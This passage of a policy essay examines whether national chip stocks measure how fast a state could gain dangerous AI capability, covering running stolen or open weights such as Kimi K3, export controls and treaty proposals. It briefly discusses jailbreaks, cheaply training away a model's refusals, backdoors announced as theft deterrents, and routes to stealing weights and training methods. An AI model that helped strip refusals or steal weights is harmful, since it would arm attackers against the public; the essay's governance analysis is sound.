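A model only outputs text, so to work as an agent it needs a harness, software that carries out its commands and returns the results. Moonshot warns that K3's output can become very unstable if the harness does not return all of the model's earlier reasoning to it. Among harnesses that do this, the choice seems to matter little. K3 scored 67.5 on a programming test with Moonshot's own harness and 67.3 with a minimal public one, so a thief could probably adapt a public harness.

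For an open release, all of this can be very quick. On 28 July, the day after K3's weights came out, the cloud company Hyperstack (2026) had the model answering questions eleven minutes after starting the software. The test used no special hardware, only 32 H100s at a total of $64 an hour.

Those 32 chips could not have trained the model. Moonshot trained the previous generation on 15.5 trillion tokens, according to its technical report *Kimi K2* (2025). If K3 was trained on the same number, its pre-training took about 9.7×10²⁴ operations by the usual rule of thumb. At 40% of peak speed, 32 H100s would need 24 years to do this, and 10,000 would need four weeks. The frontier-scale training run in the earlier example used 100,000 H100s, about 3,000 times as many as it takes to run K3.

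The minimum number of chips rises as models grow. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K2-Thinking Deployment Guide* lists eight H200s as the smallest setup for a version of K2, which has a trillion weights, and K3 needs 16. Sixteen chips is still a very small share of any national chip stock.

### How many copies a chip stock can run

A "copy" can mean a full set of weights in memory or one of the many conversations that a single set handles at once. Sharing a set is efficient because the chips can read a weight from memory once and use it for several conversations. OpenZeka tested K3 on one server with eight B300s and found that it could answer 64 short requests at the same time, or eight per chip. The server generated about 1,800 tokens a second in total, or 28 per request, which is several times faster than most people read.

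Agents are much more demanding because they work with long texts. In SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B300* (2026), each chip processed 7,855 tokens a second, including input, while replaying recorded coding sessions, with every user receiving 30 tokens a second. According to SemiAnalysis' *AgentX v1.0 methodology*, a typical request in these sessions has 142,000 tokens of input, mostly already in the cache, and only 444 of output, so a chip completes about one request every 18 seconds. Writing 444 tokens at 30 a second takes about 15 seconds, so each chip has on average about 0.8 agents writing at any moment.

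| Chip stock | Sets of weights on H100s (32 chips each) | Sets of weights on B300s (8 chips each) | Short conversations at once on B300s | Coding agents writing at once on B300s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 31 | 125 | 8,000 | 800 |
| 10,000 | 312 | 1,250 | 80,000 | 8,000 |
| 100,000 | 3,125 | 12,500 | 800,000 | 80,000 |

The last column is the roughest, because it combines a throughput figure with medians. It is probably also too low. Agents spend part of their time waiting for programs to finish, so more agents can be working at once than are generating text. Quilici and colleagues ran 384 coding sessions at once on eight B300s, or 48 per chip, with another large open model, DeepSeek V4 Pro.

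The software for running K3 was also new, since SemiAnalysis tested the model within three weeks of the release of its weights. In SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek V4 Pro on B300*, V4 Pro processed about 12 times as many tokens per chip as K3 at the same speed per user. V4 Pro uses about half as many weights per token and takes up less memory, but this probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) reports that setups for running V4 Pro had improved almost daily since its release, so K3's figures would probably have risen too.

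On older chips, the numbers would be much worse than the table's H100 column suggests. Quilici and colleagues found that chips of the H100's generation run K3 poorly in long coding sessions and need specially written kernels. Nvidia says its GB300 systems run up to 20 times as many V4 Pro agents per megawatt as the H200. Nvidia has an obvious interest in that comparison, and "up to" probably means the most favourable setting. Even so, two stocks with the same number of chips can clearly differ a lot in how many agents they support.

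### First use, use at scale and the next model

How many chips are enough depends on what the holder wants to do with the weights.

| Aim | Chips needed for a model like K3 | What else the holder needs |
|---|---|---|
| First use: run a few copies | 8 B300s, 16 H200s or 32 H100s | Serving software, settings and a harness |
| Use at scale: serve many users or agents | From 64 chips to hundreds of thousands | Electricity, and engineers to tune the system |
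| Next model: train a successor | About 100,000 H100s for 145 days at the frontier, plus experiments | Training recipe, data and research staff |

A chip count is almost useless as a measure of latency to first use. Nearly any government could buy 32 H100s, or rent them at Hyperstack's price for about $560,000 a year. A thief might not want to put stolen weights on rented chips, but anyone can run an open model on them. The time to first use is the time to obtain the weights plus the time to set up the software, which for K3 could be less than a day.

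No fixed number of chips counts as use at scale. Moonshot recommends running K3 on groups of at least 64 closely linked chips, because large groups are more efficient, and a research institute might need only one such group. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that OpenAI had enough computing power to run about seven million digital workers, though it warned that AI could not yet do everything human workers do. Epoch put that computing power at around 10²⁵ operations a day, which would take about 290,000 H100s running at 40% of peak speed. An actor with the same weights and only 1,000 chips could get help of the same quality, but far less of it.

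Training a successor takes the same chips as running the current model at scale. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* says Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions after K3's launch because it was short of computing power. In Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, Lambert notes that Chinese labs have much less computing power than American ones, but can devote more of it to training because Chinese customers took up AI later. A state that acquires weights must also divide its chips between running the model and training the next one. If it uses all 10,000 of its chips to run the model, it has none left for training.

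### Does expensive inference make stolen weights less valuable?

In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argued that stolen weights could lose much of their value if developers came to rely more on inference. Models can use more inference to give better answers, by writing out more reasoning first or trying a problem many times. As a rule of thumb, Ord suggests that using ten times as much inference on a task helps about as much as five times as much pre-training (ten to the power 0.7).

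Ord considers a case where training stays at the level of GPT-4 while developers use 100 times as much inference. Someone who stole the model's weights would save only the cost of training a GPT-4-level model, which at the time was falling by about a factor of four each year, and would still have to pay for the inference. At the scale on which leading companies run their models, inference would be most of the total cost. Open weights would lose value for the same reason.

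Ord cites an estimate by Dario Amodei of Anthropic that the chips used to train a frontier model could then run millions of copies of it. If each task took 100 times as much inference, those chips could also run only 1% as many copies, and the 800,000 short conversations in the table would fall to 8,000.

Whether this makes theft much less worthwhile depends on how many chips the thief wants to run the model on. At Hyperstack's rate of $2 per H100 per hour, the 145-day example training run on 100,000 chips would cost about $700 million. Running the stolen weights on 100,000 H100s for a year would cost about $1.75 billion, so the theft would have saved less than a third of the combined cost of training and running the model. Running a single copy on 32 H100s for a year would cost $560,000, and the theft would have saved 99.9% of the combined cost.

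Ord presented stalled training as a scenario rather than a forecast, and it has not happened. Developers kept enlarging their training runs, so a thief who takes the finished weights avoids more computation. Developers have also used a lot of inference during training, a second possibility that Ord discusses. Moonshot trained nine specialised teacher models for K3 and distilled them into one. During training and evaluation, it also created 51.2 million sandboxes, isolated computers in which the model could practise tasks. The published file contains whatever this work added to K3's abilities, so users don't have to repeat it.

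Recent prices suggest that even heavy inference is cheap for a small number of tasks. On B300s, K3 costs about $0.10 per million tokens, counting input and output, at 50 tokens a second per user if the chips stay busy. A typical request from the coding sessions therefore costs 1.4 cents, and would cost $1.42 if K3 needed 100 times as much inference. Moonshot would charge about nine cents for the typical request if 90% of the input was already in its cache. With DeepSeek V4 Pro on the same kind of chip, that request costs about a tenth of a cent.

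Ord has a point about the newest models, which are not getting cheaper to run in every respect. DeepSeek-R1 used 37 billion weights per token, and K3 uses nearly three times as many. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) finds that Moonshot, unlike DeepSeek, did not price its model as a discount substitute for closed ones. Offering K3 to millions of people would be very expensive.

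But many of the harms that worry governments don't require millions of users. Ord recognises this, and says that someone could use perhaps 100,000 times the normal inference on a few important tasks. For a coding request with 444 tokens of output, that would be about 44 million tokens. At the speed OpenZeka measured, one server with eight B300s could generate them in about seven hours if the work could be split into short pieces. Ord's main reservation is that many methods stop helping long before that point, though he adds that labs were quickly raising the limit.

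In Epoch AI's Firefox experiment, a working attack cost about $1,000, and a criminal or a state might need only one. A state could easily afford one even at 100 times that price. Ord's argument therefore holds up well for use at scale, where a thief with few chips is at a disadvantage, but it offers little reassurance about first use.

### The recipe, the staff and the successor

An actor with the weights file can use that one model and train it further, as Cursor did with Kimi K2.5. Building a better model from scratch takes what Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call algorithmic insights, the new techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or more efficient. These insights cover pre-training, such as how to choose the data, as well as later stages of training and running the finished model. Together with the data, they make up most of the training recipe.

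Brass-Gershovich and colleagues contrast stealing weights with stealing a research insight. Stolen weights give the thief a capability to use at once, without any research. A stolen insight provides nothing to run, but the thief can apply it to successive generations of models. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method that made chatbots helpful enough for the public. Someone who stole it before it was published would have had no new model, but could have improved every model they trained afterwards.

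Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that a stolen recipe for training a model is valuable only with enough computing power, data and engineering talent. A thief without these would be like Libya, which had bomb designs it could not use. Such a thief could still sell the recipe to a better-equipped state, so a theft by one country might shorten the time another needs to develop a new model.

Even a generous release can leave out much of the recipe for a model. With K3, Moonshot published the weights, a 47-page technical report and some of its training software. It did not publish the training data, as Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* points out, so nobody else can reproduce the model from scratch. Other developers can still learn from the report, which describes, for example, how Moonshot spread work evenly across 896 specialised parts of the model (its "experts"). A thief who took only the weights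 of a closed model would have no report and would have to work backwards from the file.

Training a model with outdated methods takes more computing than training an equally good one with current methods. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, like Rahman, estimate that better methods make training about three times as efficient each year. Moonshot says that K3 turns computing into ability about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2, which came out a year earlier. At a threefold rate, an actor that stopped learning new methods today would, in two years, need about nine times as many chips as an up-to-date rival to train an equally good model in the same time.

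Insights are harder to protect than weights. A developer can keep weights on a few guarded servers, but insights are in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads. Experts whom RAND consulted said some of the most important insights are short enough to explain at a party. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to obtain insights. The 20 experts rated human routes, such as recruiting or eavesdropping on staff, as highly feasible for every level of attacker, including amateurs. Rate limits on a data center's network would not stop an employee from describing a training method over the phone.

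But a state that knows a method also needs people who can make it work. In a large training run, staff have to notice when something is going wrong and decide what to change, and much of that skill comes from earlier runs. A state could hire people who have it, and RAND's recommendations for departing employees suggest that developers should worry about this. A state that obtained the weights, the recipe and some experienced staff would still need a large chip stock to build a successor, so its chip count would again be a useful guide to its latency.

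### How quickly acquired weights age

One measure of how fast acquired weights become outdated is how long a model remains its developer's best. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026) lists release dates for successive Kimi models: 4 September 2025 for an updated K2, 27 January 2026 for K2.5, 20 April for K2.6 and 16 July for K3. K3.1 Pro's weights followed on 4 November. The average gap between releases was about three and a half months.

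Some of these steps were small. On *JFinBench* (2026), a test based on Japanese financial certification exams, K3.1 Pro scored 3.5 points higher than K3. Both models are the same size, so a holder of K3 could switch to the newer weights without changing chips. Users of open weights fall behind only if they stop downloading new versions or developers stop publishing them, but someone who steals weights has to steal again to get a newer version.

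The money a thief saves also shrinks with time, because reproducing the model gets cheaper. Ord's figure of a fourfold fall in cost each year still looks about right, since a threefold yearly gain from better methods multiplied by Rahman's 1.37-fold gain from hardware gives 4.1. At that rate, matching a model that cost $700 million to train would cost about $170 million after a year and a little over $40 million after two.

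The decline is steeper relative to the frontier, because developers are also using more computing power. The computing power used in training runs has been growing fivefold a year. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues combine this with the threefold gain in efficiency and conclude that effective computing rises more than tenfold a year. The product is 15, so the frontier's effective computing doubles about every three months. This overstates the loss of usefulness, because 15 times the computing does not make a model 15 times as capable.

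A stolen closed model also loses its exclusivity once anyone can download an open model that is as good, which has usually taken four to seven months on the tests described earlier. The open model need not be as large as K3. *K2-Horizon* (2026) presents an open model from November with 375 billion weights, less than a seventh of K3's total. It scored higher than OpenAI's closed GPT-5.6 Terra on one test of using software tools, although Terra was run at less than its maximum reasoning effort.

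None of this reduces what the old model can do. K3 will write the same code in 2030 as it does now, and better serving software and newer chips will make it cheaper to run. But it will fall behind other people's newer models. That matters a great deal for hacking, where defenders with a newer model can find and fix the weaknesses an attacker's older model would have exploited. It matters much less for a task that stays the same, such as explaining how to make a known poison. If an agreement halted the development of stronger models, acquired weights would stay competitive for much longer.

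A bomb is more like the poison. If China had sold Jalloud a warhead in 1970, it could still have destroyed a city after other countries had built better ones. Libya would have had to maintain it, and advances in missile defence might have made it harder to deliver. But an old bomb can deter even enemies with newer ones, as long as they believe it will work.

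## Laws and treaty proposals that control weights

Limits on chip sales do little to constrain a state that already has finished weights, so governments have begun to write rules for the models themselves. The United States has tried two kinds. Some rules restrict the weights, so a company can't send the file abroad without permission. Others restrict access, so certain people can't use a model even though it stays on its developer's servers.

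### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the US Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule. Most of it limited how many advanced chips companies could sell to each country, but it also made weights a controlled export for the first time. Companies needed a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, though firms based in the United States and 18 allied countries were largely exempt. The rule also covered some weights trained abroad, if the developer used chips made with American technology.

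Open-weight models of any size needed no licence. The department judged that the benefits of publishing them still outweighed the risks, and a licence for a file that anyone can download would have achieved little. The rule also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one. If officials had judged power by test results, most weights would have become exempt within months as open models caught up. The control would have lasted much longer if they had judged power by the number of operations used in training, because open models get similar results with far fewer operations.

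That difference is also a weakness of the 10²⁶ threshold. Kimi K2.5 slightly outscores Grok 4 but was trained with far less compute than the threshold, so an American company that trained as efficiently as Moonshot would not have needed a licence to export weights as capable as Grok 4's.

A licence requirement does not stop someone from stealing weights, so the rule also set security conditions. Operators of large data centers abroad had to protect their networks and buildings and vet their staff before they could import chips in bulk or hold controlled weights.

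On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with the AI Diffusion Rule, the Trump administration announced that it was withdrawing the rule, which it considered too burdensome. It promised a replacement but did not say what it would contain, according to the law firm Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. Most of the options the firm discussed, such as new controls on Southeast Asian countries where smugglers operate, were about chips.

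### The withdrawal of two Claude models

A year later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to models that people were already using. On 12 June 2026, it forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which came back on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, described the order as a federal ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Claude Mythos 5. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were presumably the two withdrawn models.

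The legal basis was export control law. President Trump's executive order on frontier models, issued earlier that month, set up only a voluntary review framework. Just Security explained that a compulsory permit system would have needed an existing statute or a new one from Congress. Export control law already existed, and it treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner as an export even inside the United States. That may be why the order on Fable 5 targeted foreign users. Anthropic could hardly check every user's nationality, so a ban on foreigners probably amounted to a ban on everyone.

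The Brennan Center's description fits a control on access. Users of Fable 5 receive text, while the weights stay on servers that Anthropic chooses. The order may also have barred Anthropic from sending the weights abroad, but that wasn't necessary to take the models out of use.

The order that made Fable 5 unavailable for nineteen days would have interrupted anyone distilling the model, but not a state that had stolen its weights. The order worked only because Anthropic had kept the weights private. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 the same month, and no government can recall them.

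Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary. The decision apparently followed a report from Amazon about a jailbreak (a way of getting around a model's safeguards), and officials had not run a formal test or agreed on what would make a model too dangerous to release. The government was already on bad terms with Anthropic, so Transformer found it hard to tell whether safety was the motive.

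OpenAI soon came under similar pressure. On 26 June it confirmed that it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations vetted by the federal government, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). In early August the administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the framework is voluntary in name only.

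Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework leaves out open models. The framework depends on developers' cooperation, and Joseph Hoefer of the public affairs firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that it was never going to suit Chinese models such as Kimi K3. Stratfor warns that restrictions on American models could help Chinese developers sell theirs abroad. A foreign customer refused an American model can download a Chinese one that is a few months behind, so the restrictions delay access to a given capability more than they prevent it.

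### China's draft export list

On 16 October 2026, China's Commerce Ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the controls would apply when a company deploys a restricted model abroad, but foreigners could still use the model through a website, app or programming interface. This is roughly the opposite of the American order in June, which stopped people from using models whose weights had not moved.

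The draft exempts technology already published in open-source releases or papers and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. The ministry said most AI technology would stay freely exportable. Until a final list takes effect, companies have to register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

Anyone can therefore keep downloading Kimi K3. But a new model isn't public until its developer publishes it, so the exemption may not cover first releases. If each first release needed even a simplified licence, Beijing would have some control over the length of the release lag. The draft doesn't seem to have stopped such releases so far. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro less than three weeks after it appeared.

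### Three plans for chips, training and weights

Researchers have proposed much broader controls, often modelled on nuclear ones. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that great powers deter each other from racing to build superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly everything) and keep dangerous AI away from terrorists. Hendrycks runs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes four institutions: national regulation,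 an international inspectorate, an agreement on chip exports, and a joint AI project led by the United States.

| Plan | Chips | New training | Finished weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | License sales, track each chip and stop smuggling | No ban, but rivals threaten to sabotage any bid for dominance | Guard them against terrorists and insiders; agree not to publish the most dangerous |
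| Scher and colleagues | Move all but the smallest clusters into monitored sites | Ban runs above 10²⁴ operations, and further training of existing models above 10²³ | Let people keep using existing models |
| Belfield | Export advanced chips in quantity only to states with approved safeguards | Assess large runs in advance; eventually do most of them in the joint project | Keep them central, or send them to licensed organisations and watch for copying |

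Hendrycks and colleagues give weights the most attention. They propose three kinds of measures against "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. Compute security keeps chips away from these actors, information security protects weights and research ideas, and AI security involves making models refuse dangerous requests and checking who the customers are. As part of information security, they suggest that companies announce that their weights contain hidden backdoors. A thief would then have to worry that the model was unsafe to use, whether or not the backdoors existed.

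They also want an international ban on publishing the weights of any model with the skills of an expert virologist, because nobody could withdraw the weights once they were published. In the United States, such a ban might conflict with freedom of speech. American law treats some nuclear information as secret even if a private citizen works it out, but the courts have never settled whether that is constitutional. Scher and colleagues point to a 1979 case in which the government tried to stop *The Progressive* from printing an account of how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

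Hendrycks and colleagues rely on sabotage against rival powers. A state that feared a rival's AI project could corrupt its training data, attack its cooling systems or, as a last resort, bomb the data center. They list stealing the weights among the milder steps. But sabotage works best against large projects that take months. A state that had already acquired the weights could run them on a few machines in an ordinary building, which would be very hard to find, and could keep spare copies elsewhere.

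### Existing models under a halt

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has fifteen articles, none devoted to weights. They concede in their notes that people will keep using models whose weights are already public, because preventing this isn't feasible. They think large modifications can feasibly be prevented, so the draft caps further training of existing models at 10²³ operations. Cursor used about 170 times that many to train Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5.

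Small modifications would remain easy, because training runs below 10²² operations would need no approval. For Kimi K3, that limit allows about 16 billion tokens of further training, far more than anyone needs to remove a model's refusals. Scher and colleagues also recognise that an old model can improve without any training, as users find better ways to prompt it.

The draft's chip rules would also affect inference, but more for some models than others. They apply to any cluster that is faster than 16 H100s or has more than their combined 1,280 gigabytes of memory. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1,560 gigabytes, so anyone running the full model would need a monitored site. GLM-5.2 runs on eight H200s, which have about 1,130 gigabytes in total and are no faster than eight H100s, so its users could stay outside the monitoring. Scher and colleagues included the memory limit to prevent hidden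 training across many small clusters, so its effect on who can run which model is unintended.

Even at a monitored site, inspectors would mainly check that nobody was training a new model, which is much easier than checking what an existing model is being used for. With current methods, for instance, training needs far faster connections between chips than inference does, so slow cables can rule out training. Scher and colleagues write that if developers had already trained a model that could cause a catastrophe through inference alone, a treaty would have to control inference too, with more invasive measures.

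The draft therefore depends on a halt coming before such a model exists. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought existing models were not obviously good enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. That is less reassuring now that an early version of K3 has helped with its own development and leading labs hold stronger, unreleased models. A state that stole one of those models before signing the treaty could honestly declare all its chips and still have the model.

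### Sending weights out like reactor fuel

Belfield accepts that a trained model is intangible but argues that inspectors can still control the training, which takes enormous amounts of equipment and electricity. In the plan's final stages, the joint project would do most of the largest training runs. It could let people in member states use the models over the internet, or send the weights to licensed companies and agencies to adapt for local use. Belfield compares this to an enrichment plant that ships low-enriched uranium to power stations. Inspectors would watch for copying and for further training that gave a model dangerous abilities.

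The comparison with reactor fuel makes controlling weights look easier than it is. Inspectors can count fuel rods but not secret copies of a file. A state would also have to enrich reactor fuel further to make a bomb, whereas the weights Belfield would send out are already finished. Encrypting the weights would help only as long as nobody tampered with the machines abroad.

Belfield's proposed agreement on chip exports borrows the Non-Proliferation Treaty's rule that makes nuclear exports conditional on inspections, but has no counterpart to the treaty's ban on handing over finished weapons. A state that broke the agreement would lose access to new chips. This is a serious penalty for a state that wants to train frontier models, since chips soon become outdated, but it would matter much less to a state that only wanted to run weights it already had.

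### Which thieves should labs try to stop?

Hendrycks and colleagues think labs should defend themselves against well-resourced terrorists and ideologically motivated employees, but that protection against the most capable states is implausible. They say such protection could take years of extreme effort, and American companies could lose much of their talent. By their account, more than a tenth of the researchers at most of these companies are Chinese nationals, and many others would struggle to get a security clearance. They also argue that a model that could help build weapons of mass destruction may be much less dangerous if a rival power steals it than if it is released publicly, because terrorists are far more likely than governments to make a bioweapon.

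Belfield disagrees about the goal and would require the joint project to withstand espionage by states. Belfield acknowledges that staff might have to work in windowless rooms without their phones or programs like Slack, and that recruitment would suffer. Belfield expects companies to accept this only if governments impose it on all of them and help them comply.

The SL5 Task Force's target of 2028 or 2029 supports Hendrycks and colleagues' estimate of how long such protection would take. They also have a good case for putting terrorists first if the main danger is a bioweapon. But their category of rogue actors includes small pariah states, and North Korea, a pariah state with very capable hackers, might get past security designed to stop terrorists. A superpower that stole the weights could also fail to secure its copy, and if an employee or another thief then published them, terrorists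 would get them too.

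## Whether chip stocks still measure latency

Treaty plans that count, license or move chips rest on an argument that their designers rarely set out in full:

1. The dangerous capability exists only in models that took a very large amount of computing to train.
2. A state that wants such a model has to train it.
3. Training one in a useful time takes a great many chips, and inspectors can count chips.
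4. So a state's chip stock sets the shortest time in which it could have the capability.

The conclusion follows if the first three claims are true. Each has critics, but some objections are much stronger than others.

### The case for counting chips

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists three properties that make computing power easier to govern than data, algorithms or finished models. It is detectable, because large training runs need buildings full of equipment that draw a lot of power. It is excludable, because governments can refuse to sell advanced chips to someone. It is quantifiable, because anyone can count operations. A file of weights has none of these properties to a useful degree, because anyone with a copy can secretly make more.

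The supply of advanced AI chips is also very concentrated. According to Belfield, many steps in making them have only one to three manufacturers, while each of the goods that nuclear exporters jointly control has between 6 and 59. Only about one in 400,000 chips is an advanced AI chip, so inspectors could ignore almost all chips.

Ansari reviewed 20 hardware mechanisms for checking on AI and found that the ones a treaty most needs are the least mature. Meters built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. Software can already distinguish AI training from other work with 95% accuracy, but researchers haven't systematically tested it on operators who try to disguise their work.

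This is less of a problem for measuring latency than for enforcing a treaty. Latency is about what a state could do, so the inspector needs to know how many chips the state has and how fast they are, not what they are used for today. Counting chips is the easy part of the inspector's job, at least when the state hasn't hidden them.

### Does a dangerous capability need a large model?

In *The LLM Mirage*, Gupta and Reddie (2026) dispute the belief that a system's danger depends mainly on how much computing went into building it, which is the "mirage" of the title. They point out that Ukraine's military uses models with only millions of weights, about a thousandth the size of the smallest language models. These run on small Nvidia boards roughly one-fourteenth as powerful as an H200. Someone in China has put together a dataset, Zhousidun, for training a model to find the radar and missile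 components on American and allied destroyers. A state could probably train that kind of model on hardware too modest for chip inspectors to count.

These are real military capabilities, but the people who design AI treaties worry most about others, such as designing a virus or speeding up AI research, which a model that recognises a radar can't do. The examples show that a chip stock is a poor measure of latency to military AI in general. It could still be a measure of latency to broad expert ability, which has so far tended to appear first in models from very large training runs.

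Once a capability exists, however, reproducing it takes less computing. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, for example, matched Grok 4 with far less. The claim that a dangerous capability requires enormous computing is therefore most accurate when the capability first appears, and it becomes less accurate every year after that.

It is also unclear what capability AI latency should be measured against. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that a state either has nuclear weapons or doesn't, and that even an old, crude one changes its position, while the value of AI rises gradually with performance. If that is right, an AI latency figure is meaningless until someone sets a threshold. Nuclear inspectors use one bomb's worth of material. An AI inspector would have to choose a test, such as breaking into a certain kind of network without help, and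 the same state would have a different latency for each test.

Gupta and Reddie want governments to define the harm they are trying to prevent and then test what systems can do, using benchmarks that they keep up to date. That would help define which capabilities count as the endpoint when measuring latency, but testers can only test a model they can run. To estimate how soon a state will have a model it doesn't have yet, an inspector still needs some theory of where models come from.

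### Are chips like uranium?

Belfield calls the analogy between AI training and uranium enrichment "highly suggestive", because both depend on a hard-to-make input that governments might be able to regulate. AI Frontiers replies that AI has no input that governments can withhold as they withhold plutonium and enriched uranium. Chips come closest, but smugglers have reportedly taken many advanced Nvidia chips to China, Chinese companies may eventually make equally good ones, and better algorithms keep reducing the number developers need.

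Others draw similar lessons from the American export controls. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) concludes that controls on hardware alone will not stop China from further developing advanced AI. Gupta and Reddie note that Chinese companies trained strong models, including DeepSeek-R1, on chips that complied with the controls. An article in Lawfare argues that three years of tightening the controls did not open a lasting gap. It reports that Chinese open-weight models accounted for under 2% of traffic in late 2024 on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to different models, and about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026.

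Most of these objections concern whether governments can withhold chips, but measuring latency only requires counting them. An inspector can count a chip that complies with export rules at its actual speed. Two of the objections do affect the measure. The count misses smuggled chips, so the state looks further from having a model than it is. Better methods also reduce the number of operations needed for training, so the same chips can produce a model sooner. If methods improve threefold in a year, the four-year example run on 10,000 H100s shrinks to about 16 months. An inspector can correct for this by regularly revising the number of operations, so the claim that training takes many countable chips still holds in a weaker form.

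The comparison would be more accurate if both sides compared chips with centrifuges, since neither is used up in making its product. Training data would then correspond to uranium ore, and finished weights to enriched uranium. Counting chips to measure AI latency is like counting enrichment plants to measure nuclear latency, and both counts miss a state that gets the product from someone else. This gap matters more for AI because, as the Lawfare article points out, a deployed commercial model can't be physically contained as enriched uranium can.

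Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, blames nuclear analogies for misdirecting AI policy. But Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI and argues that a comparison can be useful even where it fails, because learning that a nuclear policy wouldn't work for AI is also a lesson. That seems right here. The comparison between chips and centrifuges works well until training finishes, which makes it fairly easy to see where a chip count fails as a measure of latency.

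### Does a state have to train its own model?

A state can download a model instead of training one, as Hugging Face did with GLM-5.2. Belfield names several developments that would weaken the case for controlling chips, such as an end to the gains from larger training runs, or a way to spread training over many small sites. These developments all concern how training works, and the list omits the possibility that a state skips training altogether.

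Without this claim, the conclusion about the shortest time no longer follows. The training time that an inspector calculates from a chip count is how long the state would need if every other route failed, and other routes can only shorten the wait. Judged by its chips, a state with 10,000 H100s looks four years away from a frontier model, but it could have one in four to seven months by waiting for an open release. The chip count can therefore overestimate how long a dangerous capability would take to arrive, which is more dangerous than underestimating it.

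Even an inspector who found every smuggled chip and knew the latest training methods, and so could estimate very accurately how long it would take to train a model, would have no information about how long it would take to obtain finished weights instead.

According to AI Frontiers, states have much less reason to stockpile controlled chips if open models that closely trail closed ones are good enough for most business, criminal and military purposes. A small chip stock might then mean either that a state is far from having a dangerous model or that it has decided to download one.

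### Three defences of the chip count

Open release of weights is common, so a defender of chip counts could call acquired weights too rare to matter only for capabilities that no open model has yet. Even then the defence is fairly weak, since a single successful theft is enough to defeat it. Nobody has publicly confirmed a theft of a frontier lab's weights, though thefts by governments would probably stay secret. Hatz recounts that Ord, in a 2022 study of the atomic bomb's development, pointed to the precedent of Soviet spies getting through the Manhattan Project's security. Ord concluded that key ideas would leak from an AI project even if it were as secure as Los Alamos.

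The defender could also say that weights are not much use without chips to run them on, and there is good evidence for this at scale. Asia Society's *America's Technology Siege Is Working* reports that Zhipu AI had to cap daily sign-ups for its coding product at 20% of their earlier level because demand had overwhelmed its servers. DeepSeek's service also degrades regularly, which Asia Society takes as a sign of too few chips for inference. Both companies have the weights of their own models, so a lack of weights can't explain these problems.

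Asia Society and the Lawfare article mostly measure different things, which is why they seem to disagree about whether the chip controls work. The controls appear to have done more to limit how many people Chinese companies can serve than to limit how good their models are. This supports using chip counts to measure use at scale, but not first use, because 32 H100s are enough to run Kimi K3.

Finally, the defender could point out that a state that has stolen or downloaded a model's weights still needs chips to train the next model. This defence holds up well, although the weights give the state a head start and a strong enough model could do some of the research.

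| Defence | First use | Use at scale | Next model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquired weights are rare | Holds weakly, and only for capabilities that no open model has | Same as for first use | Hardly matters, because the state has to train anyway |
| Running a model takes chips | Fails, because a few dozen are enough | Holds | Holds, because running and training compete for the same chips |
| Weights bring no successor | Fails | Fails | Holds, though the weights give a head start |

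For first use, a chip count therefore shows little more than whether the state could run one copy.

### How nuclear inspectors count routes

Nuclear inspectors had a similar problem in the early 1990s, when it emerged that they had missed a secret weapons programme in Iraq while concentrating on declared plants. The IAEA has since widened its focus. Its *Development of a Safeguards approach* states that the agency plans its work for each state by analysing the plausible paths to weapons-usable material.

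*Quantifying Detection Probabilities for Proliferation Activities in Undeclared Facilities*, by Listner, Canty and colleagues, describes a way to rank the routes a state could take to nuclear weapons material. The analyst draws a network whose points are forms of nuclear material and whose lines are the processes that connect them. A state can divert material from a declared plant, misuse a declared plant, build a secret one, or secretly import what it needs. Experts grade each step from 0 to 3 for technical difficulty, time and cost, where 3 is the least attractive to the state. Software then finds every route through the network and ranks the routes by their total grades. It keeps all the technically plausible routes, since a state might choose an unattractive one because nobody is watching it.

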